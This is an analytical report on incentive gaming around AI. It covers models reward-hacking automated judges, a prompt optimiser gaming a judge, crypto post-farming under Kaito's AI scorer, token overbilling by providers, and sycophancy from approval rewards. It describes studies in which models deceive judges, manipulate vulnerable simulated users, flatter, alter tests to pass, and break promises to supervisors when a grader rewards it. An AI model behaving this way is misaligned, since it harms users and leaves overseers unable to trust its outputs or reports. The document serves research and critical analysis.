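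Poor results could also have come from the training method, so Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then gained 5.4 percentage points of accuracy (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6). No judge had produced a detectable gain. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it may have failed to improve under a judge because of its own limits or the short training. Those factors are less likely to explain why it lost accuracy under the weaker judges, because its accuracy was still 32% at step 150 when correct answers were the reward.

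During training under the 3-billion judge, the smaller model's accuracy on its practice problems rose from 24% to a peak of 39%. The model varies its answers at random during practice, and Wang's checks suggest that most of the rise came from the answers varying less. Its single most likely answer was right about as often as before.

These models are tiny by the standards of December 2026, and a leading model would rarely accept 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning first, each pairing had two to four runs, and all the problems came from one set. The study is stronger evidence that a fixed judge's error rate can multiply when rewards depend on its verdicts than of how large a modern judge's error rate would be.

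### A good test score offers limited protection

Testing a judge beforehand is still worthwhile. Across Wang's 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that had been better at scoring correct answers above wrong ones tended to be hacked less (rank correlation −0.69). But several pairings shared a model or a judge, so they give less evidence than 12 independent tests would.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case where the test gave a misleading result. They studied tasks without an answer key, such as writing an essay, and used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a gold-standard judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then trained other language models to earn high scores from those judges. Some of the smaller judges gave a score at once, while others reasoned in writing first.

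On ordinary answers, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But the reasoning judge worked better in training. Every model trained against a judge that didn't reason ended up severely hacking it. Most reached that judge's top score of 9, while the gold-standard judge's scores for the same answers fell. Using a larger judge delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it.

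Models trained against the reasoning judges also scored highly with the gold-standard judge. When the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to produce text that misled the judge instead of doing what the user asked. It used the same strategy throughout about 100 examples. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to warn of this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

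The deception also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public test of chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 preferred the small Llama model's creative writing to the standard comparison model's about 90% of the time, which put it ahead of Google's much more capable Gemini 2.5. Both judges date from 2025, and current ones may be harder to fool. The two other models in the experiment didn't match this result, so a trick that works on one judge won't always work on another. The result also depended on training the reasoning judges on the gold standard's own written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained judges without it, the resulting models scored well only with the judge they had trained against.

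A firm that checks its judge against a second, stronger language model could therefore find that the two agree closely, even though both rate worthless sessions highly. Human labels avoid this particular problem, at least when the labelers read the sessions closely.

Automated judges can also be inaccurate when nobody is trying to fool them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a report on months of running automated systems for contract review and code assessment, describes a judge that rated code on a five-point scale. Its scores exactly matched the reference scores for 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune its instructions, but for only 51.9% of all 54 directories. If it still matched on 12 of the original 15, it matched on just 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

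The gap between 80% and 52% arose because the instructions fitted the small tuning sample too closely, not because of gaming. The 80% was therefore never a good estimate for new code. The labels may also have contributed, since senior engineers had scored the 15 directories, while a language model adjusted to their scores had labelled the other 39.

### Which weakness a model finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses that nobody ever uses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a model in training would exploit first. They multiplied how often the model already produced a certain kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it:

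expected rewards per step = answers per step × share of that kind × acceptance rate

The same calculation applies to an office. Suppose staff send 10,000 filler sessions. One kind makes up 0.1% of them and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so staff earn 9 rewards from it. Another kind makes up 2% and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, so staff earn 60. Staff will probably learn the second kind first, although a list of the judge's errors ranked by acceptance rate would put the first kind at the top.

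The experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, seven judges and 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer. The model almost never produced such answers on its own (19 times in 174,760), and no hacking occurred in three training runs without intervention. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted examples in the data for an earlier stage of training, in amounts that didn't depend on what the judges accepted. Hacking then occurred in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the model first exploited the kind of answer with the highest predicted reward. Predictions based only on the judge's acceptance rate were right in 6 of these runs, and those based only on the model's tendency to give each kind of answer were right in 2.

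The researchers also recorded predictions before ten further runs, and nine of the predictions were right. In four of those runs, a rule blocked one kind of bad answer, and each time the model produced another kind.

Accuracy on ordinary answers also predicted hacking poorly here. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) led to hacking in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the less accurate one did so in only one of three. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept some of the meaningless answers, which rarely appear among ordinary ones.

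Hacking happened in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted answers, and in none of the runs on easy problems. The training method explains much of this difference. It compares eight answers to each problem and reinforces an answer according to its advantage, which is how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average. An answer has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight to earn a reward, but only about 0.5 if six of them do. On a hard problem, a meaningless answer that the judge accepts may be the only one rewarded, so training reinforces it strongly.

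Chicago's test scores showed a similar pattern, though for human reasons. Cheating rose mainly in weak classrooms, where honest results threatened the school. If people are paid to use AI, those whose jobs give them few real uses for it may likewise be the most tempted to produce filler.

The study is good evidence about which weakness a model finds first, but because of the planting, developers can't use it to estimate how often hacking would start in normal training.

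### Automated systems that rewrite instructions

Optimizing a model's instructions can put pressure on a judge, even without retraining the model. In Wahi's systems, one language model rewrote another's instructions, tested the result, kept the version with the best score and repeated the process.

In one case, the share of explanations that a judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at finding defects in contracts. The rewritten instructions had adapted to the wording the judge preferred, although nobody had told the system about those preferences. Anyone looking only at the scores would have seen a large improvement.

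Faults outside the judge had similar effects. In an early prototype, the rewriting model deleted a judge's whole scoring guide. The scoring software could no longer read the judge's replies and silently entered a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken instructions.

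On another occasion, faulty software had reversed some of the labels, so the system marked an agent wrong for correctly reporting that a contract lacked required tax clauses. The system then removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

The largest false result came from a leak. Agents reviewing contracts could open files that contained the expected answers, and they passed all 47 test cases. Without those files, the pass rate was 68.1%. One case contained an error that made it impossible to pass honestly, which revealed the leak.

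Wahi reports eleven kinds of failure. The test sets were small, from 9 to 100 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs. The report also promotes Wahi's own design as the answer. It shows convincingly that these failures occur in commercial work, but not how common they are.

### Kaito pays for posts

A much larger experiment with people took place on X (formerly Twitter). Kaito, a company that sells crypto market data, launched a scheme called Yaps on 11 December 2024, according to Four Pillars. Users connected their X accounts and earned points for posts about crypto. The scheme rewarded posting rather than AI use, but an automated judge decided which posts deserved points.

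Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter* explains that Kaito's AI tool analysed each post, and that an account's standing also depended on how many influential accounts followed it. The score was based on relevance, originality and engagement from other users, and engagement from accounts with a good reputation counted for more, according to Blockworks' *Crypto sentiment analytics platform Kaito AI prepares for token launch*. ChainCatcher reports that large language models read the posts in several languages and filtered out spam. The score therefore combined a judgement of the text with a measure of popularity, and users could try to raise either.

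Points entitled users to a larger share of Kaito's crypto tokens, which the company released in February 2025. One estimate at the time valued a point at $20 to $140. A few influencers earned as much as $200,000 to $300,000 for less than three months of posting, according to Bankless' *Kaito and the Rise of InfoFi*.

Posting itself is free. If a worthless post took five cents' worth of effort and could earn one point worth $20, posting would be profitable as long as the algorithm accepted more than one in 400 such posts. The five-cent figure is invented, and many posts must have earned less than a point, but with rewards this large, even a judge that rarely accepts worthless posts can make them profitable.

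While the scheme was still new, Blockworks reported that traders were swapping tips on how to earn more, and that a few accounts claimed to have received hundreds of points for meaningless posts. Kaito hadn't confirmed their claims. By June 2025, critics were complaining that people who posted hundreds of replies a day outranked those who knew the subject. Kaito responded by excluding posts that were only about rewards or rankings and by limiting how many posts could count each week, according to Okoth (2025) in *Kaito Adjusts Crypto Mindshare Algorithm After Backlash*.

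A month later, Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, admitted that the leaderboard had "swayed too far into allowing noise and farming". blocmates' *Kaito AI Just Declared War on Bots and Low-Effort Content* (2025) reports that he blamed AI tools and X's payments for popular posts. Kaito introduced a minimum reputation for the leaderboard and penalties for manipulation.

Kaito also stopped counting replies, because groups of users were replying to one another to improve their statistics. Small creators objected that the new rules would make it harder for them to grow, according to blocmates' *"KaitoFail?" New Rules Ignite War Between Big and Small Creator Accounts*. Their objection was reasonable, because a reputation requirement keeps out new accounts whether they belong to honest beginners or spammers. It therefore reduces false acceptances partly by increasing false rejections.

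On 15 January 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that X had cut off apps that reward users for posting, known in the industry as InfoFi, short for information finance. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies to ban InfoFi* (2026) reports that he said the apps had led to a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". Kaito closed Yaps and its reward leaderboards the same day. Squiffs's *KAITO Plummets as X Bans InfoFi Rewards* reports that Cookie DAO, a rival, closed Snaps, its own scheme for paying people to post, and had to work out what to do about campaigns that clients had already paid for.

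### How much of the spam was the judge's fault

Hu put much of the blame for the spam on X, which kept changing its algorithm, and on rival schemes, which were opening with varying thresholds or none at all. He wrote that Kaito had spent the past year trying stricter eligibility, higher leaderboard thresholds, filters based on users' social accounts and blockchain activity, and different incentives, but that spam had largely persisted across the crypto world.

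Hu had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument has some force. However strict Kaito's judge was, people could still post for a rival that paid for any post. A rejected post also stayed on X, where everyone else had to scroll past it, even though it earned no points. Kaito could therefore have improved its own leaderboard without making X any more pleasant to read.

The crypto data firm CryptoQuant counted 7.75 million posts about crypto by bots on 9 January 2026, an increase of 1,224%, according to Coinspeaker's *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform*. The firm attributed the increase to reward schemes in general, not to Kaito, so the figures don't show how much Kaito contributed.

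But the trouble on Kaito's own leaderboards can't be blamed on rivals. Hu's admission in July 2025 was about his own company's ranking. That September, one of Kaito's clients, GOAT Network (2025), launched a separate leaderboard that added checks for originality, quality and bots to Kaito's scores. GOAT Network praised Kaito's support, but it probably wouldn't have added these checks if the scores had already filtered out enough bad posts.

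Kaito's judge was therefore part of the problem, but how large a part can't be determined without knowing what share of worthless posts it accepted. The size of the rewards and the open entry probably mattered more. With a break-even rate of one accepted post in 400, worthless posts would still have been profitable if the judge had wrongly accepted only 1% of them. Kaito dropped open entry in its next product. Hu said he had agreed with X that a "fully permissionless distribution system is no longer viable", and that brands would instead choose the creators they wanted to work with.

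### Yupp limits what people can earn

Yupp, the website that paid people to compare chatbots' answers, offered much smaller sums. According to Tom's Guide, a thousand credits were worth $1, and a user could withdraw at most $10 a day and $50 a month. The Tom's Guide reviewer made $6 in about half an hour. At that pace, a user would reach the daily limit in about 50 minutes and the monthly limit in a little over four hours in total, but the review put typical earnings at only $1 to $5 an hour.

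Users were paid for their opinions, which are difficult to judge. When a user prefers one of two answers, there is no correct choice to check theirs against, and a careless click looks the same as a considered one. The reviewer noticed that choosing more feedback options seemed to bring larger rewards. If that was right, users had a reason to tick more boxes even when they had nothing more to say.

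Yupp also used a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to track ratings. *Investing in Yupp*, published by a16z crypto, the venture capital firm that led Yupp's $33 million funding round, argues that this could assure AI developers of the data's origin and quality. Such a record is good evidence of origin, but it can't show whether the person meant the rating.

These features make gaming plausible, but there is no good evidence that it caused Yupp's closure. TelecomLive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations* reports that the founder, Pankaj Gupta, said the company had failed to reach strong enough product-market fit, meaning too few customers needed what it sold. Powered by AI's *Yupp.ai shuts down after raising $33M from a16z crypto’s Chris Dixon* adds that AI companies now prefer to pay specialists, such as people with PhDs, for feedback during training. Nico also points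 to the shift from chatbots to agents, which made comparing two answers less useful.

AI companies may have preferred specialists partly because they distrusted ratings from people paid for each one, but that reason doesn't appear in any of these accounts. Yupp's closure isn't evidence of whether its caps worked, because the company could have lost its customers even with little gaming.

### People and models as optimisers

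The experiments with models are only a partial guide to what employees would do. Models usually produce answers much faster. In Wang's study, the smaller model produced 64 answers per training step. After about 17 steps, or 1,100 answers, the 3-billion-parameter judge's acceptance of wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting level to 100%. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, this took about 49 steps, or 3,200 answers. A worker sending 200 sessions a month would need more than five months to send 1,100.

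A firm with 1,000 such workers would send that many in about one working hour. But each worker sees only their own results, whereas training combines the results of every answer. Workers can overcome much of this disadvantage by talking to one another, as the traders who exchanged tips about Yaps did. A public leaderboard also helps, because it shows whose methods to copy.

Training also stores each discovered trick in the model's parameters, so every copy of the model has it until further training removes it. People forget, change jobs and sometimes keep a good trick to themselves, but they can also understand why a trick works and adapt it when the rule changes.

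An employee can also learn a trick they have never tried from a single message from a colleague. The model that Lyu and colleagues trained could exploit only the kinds of answer it already happened to produce, and without planted examples it found no weakness in 300 steps. Studies of models that learn by trial and error may therefore underestimate how quickly a workforce would find a rare weakness.

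Scruples, by contrast, discourage people from gaming the judge. Jacob and Levitt's estimate suggests that most of Chicago's teachers didn't cheat, although many had a reason to. An employee may also fear dismissal or dislike sending nonsense. Training a model for a reward doesn't create this reluctance unless the developer also rewards honesty or penalises deception.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) simulated 32 real regulations without the amendments that had later closed known loopholes, and trained a model to get the best outcome under each. The model found 61% of these loopholes without being asked to look for any. Its safeguards mostly reacted to openly harmful requests and seldom to an instruction to maximise a score.

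The 61% is less striking given that the same model found up to 54% when the researchers only prompted it repeatedly, without training. The model may also have seen descriptions of some of these loopholes before, and another language model simulated society. Still, optimizing for a higher score was enough for the model to find the loopholes, without any bad intention.

Employees can also use models to game the judge. Cointelegraph reports that Yaps and Snaps often led users to have AI write their posts. A person who knows what a judge accepts can ask a language model for hundreds of examples. If that cuts the effort cost of a filler session in the worked scheme from five cents to half a cent, filler becomes profitable once the judge accepts more than 1% of it. It becomes more profitable than genuine use once the judge accepts more than 31%, down from 40%.

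## When the provider or the model is rewarded for use

An employee who has a chatbot write hundreds of filler prompts also raises the income of the company that runs it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere bill for their models by the token, according to *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a comparison of how companies charge for AI. Token billing therefore rewards the provider for usage. The customer wants good answers but pays for their length, much as an employer wants good work but rewards queries. However, an employer can usually count the queries itself, while a customer has to rely on the provider's token count.

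### One text, two token counts

The same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens instead, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer would see the same word and pay twice as much. In simplified form,

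profit = price × tokens reported − cost × tokens generated

Misreporting raises the first term and leaves the second alone, so the whole price of each invented token is profit.

Requiring a provider to publish the probability that the model gave each token would let customers challenge an unlikely division of the text, but it would only partly prevent overcharging. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest division that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. In tests on a small Llama model, a simple procedure produced overcharges of up to 11.2% under the loosest standard of plausibility, and of 1.8% and 0.28% under two stricter ones. It worked at settings that make a model's wording more random, which people use for creative writing.

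### A bill for hidden reasoning

Customers can at least read the answer, but often not the reasoning tokens, which Google bills as output just as OpenAI does. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) includes a sample request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens. Suppose the visible answer has 326 tokens and the provider charges $10 per million output tokens. Leaving out the charge for input, the bill is:

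| | Tokens per request | Charge for a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Visible answer | 326 | $3,260 |
| Hidden reasoning | 2,624 | $26,240 |
| Total | 2,950 | $29,500 |

The customer can see only 11% of what the bill covers. If the provider overstated the visible tokens by 11.2%, the bill would rise by $365, or about 1%. Overstating the hidden tokens by 20% would add $5,248, or 18%, without changing any of the answers.

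Researchers have proposed several ways to audit such bills. *CoIn* (2025) has the provider store numerical fingerprints of the hidden tokens in a structure that lets the customer check a small sample without reading the reasoning. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a trusted outside auditor access to the model, and in its tests the auditor needed about 70 queries to catch a misreporting provider. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no audit can guarantee an honest count if its evidence comes from the provider being audited.

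### What investigators have found

These papers describe what a provider could do. The evidence of actual practice mainly concerns gateways and other third-party services, which sell access to other companies' models. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) tested ten commercial gateways and found inaccurate billing and cases where a gateway served a different model from the one the customer requested. Inaccurate billing can result from faulty software, so it isn't proof of fraud.

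A provider can also bill accurately for every token but secretly make the model write more. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed on four open models that hidden changes could make answers more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on average. They then looked for signs of this in 15 third-party services. Their audit sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer. If the service is already stretching its answers, the request should add little length.

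The audit flagged seven of the 15 services. Its false alarm rate on the open models had averaged under 2%, so chance alone would rarely produce seven flags, but six of the seven services scored exactly at the threshold. All seven advertised models from the GPT-5 series, and none of the four services that advertised the older GPT-4o mini was flagged. The newer models may respond differently to a request for length, and the researchers had set the threshold using other models. This could explain only part of the result, because three services that advertised the same newer models passed. Chen and colleagues kept the services anonymous and say that the results don't prove deliberate inflation.

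### Reputation, competition and charging by the character

Concern for reputation may deter a provider from misreporting, because if caught it would have broken its own terms and would lose customers. Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that companies have often taken such risks when the gain was large enough, and cite carmakers that falsified emissions data. They add that many smaller providers have little reputation to lose. The argument from reputation is stronger for a large developer than for a little-known reseller.

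Competition may make misreporting more attractive. A provider that charges 20% less per token but reports 25% more tokens earns the same on each answer (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and looks cheaper. A customer can avoid being misled by comparing total bills for the same tasks. However, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents' token use is highly variable and hard to predict, so the comparison needs many tasks.

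Charging by the character would remove a provider's reason to misreport how its model divided text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that only a charge based on the characters does this when the total price is the sum of separate charges for each token. At an average of four characters per token, $10 per million tokens is equivalent to $2.50 per million characters. The provider's average margin stays about the same, but its margin on each answer varies. With the small Llama model, the provider would lose money on 6% to 8% of answers, typically those with few characters per token, such as answers to non-English prompts. A provider might therefore prefer English-speaking customers.

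Charging by the character doesn't discourage long answers, as the paper acknowledges. It also doesn't solve the problem of hidden reasoning, since customers can't count characters they never see.

### More computation than the customer needs

A provider can also increase an honest bill by having the model do more work. Additional reasoning or additional attempts may improve an answer, but the improvement may be worth less than it costs. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, give an example with two providers that each charge 25% above cost. The customer values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. The better provider can run its model at a low or a high setting:

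| Setting | Accuracy | Cost | Price | Customer's gain | Provider's profit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| High | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

The high setting quadruples the provider's profit and halves the customer's gain. The customer still won't leave, because the rival's best offer is worth only $0.38. Competition limits the provider only by requiring it to beat the next-best offer. If a new rival offered a gain of $0.60, the provider would have to go back to the low setting.

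In experiments with small open models, the best possible total gain was up to 19% higher than the total gain the market reached. That figure depends on assumed profit margins and an assumed value for accuracy, so it shows that the loss could be substantial but doesn't measure the loss in today's market.

In *Who Pays for Thinking?*, Feng and Stiller (2026) studied services that have a model write several candidate programs and deliver the first to pass some checks. When they raised the number of attempts from one to eight and ran the tasks one at a time, bills calculated from published prices rose by a factor of 7.7 to 8.7. The cost of running the model rose by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.0, partly because the hardware can work on several candidates together. The provider therefore has a strong reason to make extra attempts if the customer pays for all of them.

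The extra attempts can still be worthwhile. In one comparison, using eight attempts instead of one produced 19 more correct programs and 8 more incorrect ones across 106 tasks. Leaving out the cost of waiting, Feng and Stiller's formula is

smallest worthwhile value of a correct program = $0.10 + 0.42 × harm from an incorrect one

If an incorrect program does no harm, eight attempts are better whenever a correct program is worth more than about 10 cents. If an incorrect program does $1 of harm, the threshold rises to 52 cents.

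Feng and Stiller then calculated what the suppliers in this comparison would do if the model's developer and the cloud company running it shared the revenue. They would choose eight attempts under token billing but only one under a flat price. A flat price would therefore save money on low-value tasks but produce fewer correct programs on valuable ones. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes the same problem more generally, noting that token billing can encourage wordiness and subscriptions lower quality.

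Charging for results avoids both problems in principle, but companies rarely do it. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* found only one such price among 52 offers from companies built around AI. One obstacle is that token use is unpredictable, and a provider that agrees a price in advance bears the cost when a task takes far more tokens than expected. *Teaming Up with AI* warns of another: if a few providers dominate the market, only large customers may have the bargaining power to negotiate such terms. Providers can also game results, since one that earns a fee for every customer complaint its agent resolves would gain by closing difficult cases early.

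### How approval becomes a training reward

A provider may also reward the model itself for use. ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users don't rate most answers, so a developer can train a second model to predict whether a user would approve of an answer, then use its predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning. The developer could also reward session length or return visits by predicting whether an answer will lead to another message or a visit the next day.

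Developers usually combine several rewards, and the weights matter. Suppose the reward is

reward = quality score + w × predicted approval

where w is the weight on approval. A user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and has a 50% chance of approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and has a 90% chance. The flattering answer gets the higher reward whenever w is above 0.75. If the developer raises w from 0.5 to 1, training will start to favour flattery, although neither score has changed.

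### Simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to win positive feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled practical use. The models reliably learned extreme ways of getting it, including manipulation and deception.

Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. This makes the manipulation hard to find by sampling. A tester who reads one conversation from each of 100 random users has a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users (0.98¹⁰⁰), and the two or so expected in a sample of that size would hardly affect average ratings.

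Real people may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones, or they may react badly and stop using the product. The experiments show that rewarding approval can teach a model these behaviours, but they provide little evidence of how often that happens in a commercial product.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real case came a few months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback to the previous version the next day.

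The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In an early assessment, OpenAI thought that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably contributed to the problem, but outsiders can't tell from this account how much.

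The tests before release did little to reveal the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials looked at ratings, direct preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model that had learned to win approval would be likely to do well on these measures, so the trial was a weak check on the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good.

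OpenAI wrote in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (reproduced on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). A person may like flattering advice today and regret following it next month, but a thumbs-up records only today's opinion. According to *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, went further and called any use of thumbs-up data "risky". OpenAI still regards the ratings as useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

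The episode supports one part of Williams and Carroll's findings, that a reward based on users' approval can push a real model towards pleasing people at their expense. But the sycophancy was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice within days, and its account doesn't describe the model singling out vulnerable users. Behaviour aimed at a small group would have been harder to spot, though it could still have affected many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and 2% of that is 10 million.

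### Training for engagement

OpenAI's account concerns ratings. OpenAI doesn't say in it that it trained GPT-4o to lengthen conversations or bring users back, so the episode is weak evidence about rewards for those outcomes, which could have different effects from rewards for ratings. For example, a quick, correct answer may earn a thumbs-up and end the session, so a reward for approval would encourage it but a reward for session length would not. A long session may mean that the user is enjoying the conversation, or that the model keeps failing to answer the question.

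Usage data can influence a model even if the developer never trains on it. OpenAI considered patterns of use when it compared a new version with the old one. If a developer tests ten versions and releases the one that people use most, it selects for use, as an employer does when it promotes the heaviest users of AI. This pressure is much weaker than training on millions of ratings, because the developer makes only a few such choices a year. People also have more opportunity to object, as OpenAI's testers did.

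### Later versions of o3 followed the grader more

A model's behaviour in training may also come to depend on what the scoring process rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The study used versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

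Pleasing the grader, the automated process that scores answers, usually looks the same as doing what the developer wants, so Højmark and colleagues designed a test in which the two conflict. They trained two copies of a model version on invented documents. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. According to the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task completed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise.

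| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. A test of falsifying reports showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so better absorption of the documents alone doesn't explain the shift.

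Two other models shifted further towards the grader's preferred style after training that rewarded cheating, in which they learned to pass coding tests by altering the tests. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was uncertain on some of those tasks. They also don't show that rewarding a model for use makes it pursue use. The grader in the documents was an automated process that scored code, and in some of the tests users' preferences conflicted with the grader's. Human ratings are less consistent than a coding test, so a model may find it harder to learn what earns high ratings. The study does make it less safe to assume that a model that behaves well while a developer rewards users' approval will still behave well if the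 developer starts to reward session length.

### When the incentives meet

Customers normally put some limit on what providers can gain from longer answers, because they notice large bills and can complain or switch providers. An employer that ranks staff by tokens weakens this limit, because the employees who see the answers benefit when they are longer, while the employer pays for them.

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) models a provider, an employee and a firm together. The firm's verified output depends on whichever is slower, the agent's work or the employee's review of it. In the paper's example, an agent that runs 40 hours a week at 50 tokens a second produces 7.2 million tokens, enough to attempt 240 tasks at 30,000 tokens each. The employee has 30 hours for review, enough for 120 tasks at 15 minutes each. Running the agent all week instead of stopping at 120 tasks doubles both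 the provider's revenue and the employee's token count, but the firm gets no more verified work.

At $10 per million tokens, the waste is $36 a week, which is small compared with the employee's weekly salary of $2,400 in the same example. But each further agent the employee leaves running adds $72.

Training on users' ratings could make this worse. An employee trying to meet a quota has little reason to read an answer carefully before approving it. If the resulting ratings favour long, polished answers, training will make such answers more common. The provider then earns more per request, and the employee reaches the token target sooner. This is an inference from the separate incentives, and the studies of billing and of training don't test the whole loop. A provider can break the loop by keeping business customers' conversations out of training, and an employer can do so by capping spending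 or dropping the ranking.

Paying for results changes the incentives that the provider and the employee share. In the paper's outcome-based arrangement, the provider receives 20% of the value of each verified fix and the employee receives a 10% bonus. On a fix worth $100, they earn $20 and $10, so both have a reason to produce good work. But if a worthless fix is verified as worth $100, they earn the same amounts and the firm loses $30.

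## Designs that make gaming pay less

In the example scheme, the judge accepts 20% of filler sessions and each accepted session pays $0.50, so a filler session earns a worker ten cents on average for five cents' worth of effort. The firm makes $46 a month per worker and would make $62 without the filler. A remedy is therefore worth up to $16 a month per worker, and far more once workers have learned what the judge accepts.

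### Smaller, capped and temporary rewards

In Baker's model, the best reward is weaker when the measure is poor. In the worked scheme, a lower payment saves money but doesn't stop the filler. A worker who cares only about money prefers filler to genuine sessions once the payment drops below about 36 cents, and still profits from filler until the payment drops below 25 cents. The firm's best safe payment is therefore 36 cents, which raises its gain from $46 to about $55.50.

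A cap can backfire if the firm puts it on the wrong number. If the firm pays for at most 50 accepted sessions a month, the worker gains more from a payment earned with filler, which takes 25 cents of effort (five attempts at five cents each), than from one earned with genuine sessions, which takes 33 cents. The worker's most profitable month becomes about 14 genuine sessions and 186 filler ones, and the firm's gain falls to about $3. If the firm instead limits the worker to 50 submitted sessions, filler uses up five submissions per payment, so the worker does 40 genuine sessions and 10 filler ones, and the firm gains $61. A colleague with 120 genuine occasions would still lose out, because only 50 could be submitted.

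A temporary reward gives people less time to learn what qualifies for it. It suits an employer who only wants staff to get started, and the three-week mandate at the Chinese online education company led to lasting use. But in the worked scheme, the genuine sessions would stop when the payments stopped, unless practice had made them easier or workers had found their own reasons to continue.

### Revising the measure as gaming appears

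American officials kept repairing a performance measure in the government's job-training programme for poor people, which Courty and Marschke (2003) followed for about 20 years in *Making Government Accountable*. The Department of Labor judged training centres partly by how many trainees had a job on the day the centre closed their case. Under an earlier version of the programme, centres chose that day freely, and some kept cases open for two or three years after last seeing the trainees.

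The department then required centres to close a case after 90 days without training. Centres responded by closing the cases of employed trainees at once and keeping the others open in the hope that those trainees would find work. Courty and Marschke estimate that employment rates would have been 20% lower on average if centres had reported them on the last day of training. The centres that timed closures this way most also had the smallest earnings gains per trainee, perhaps because timing the closures took staff away from training.

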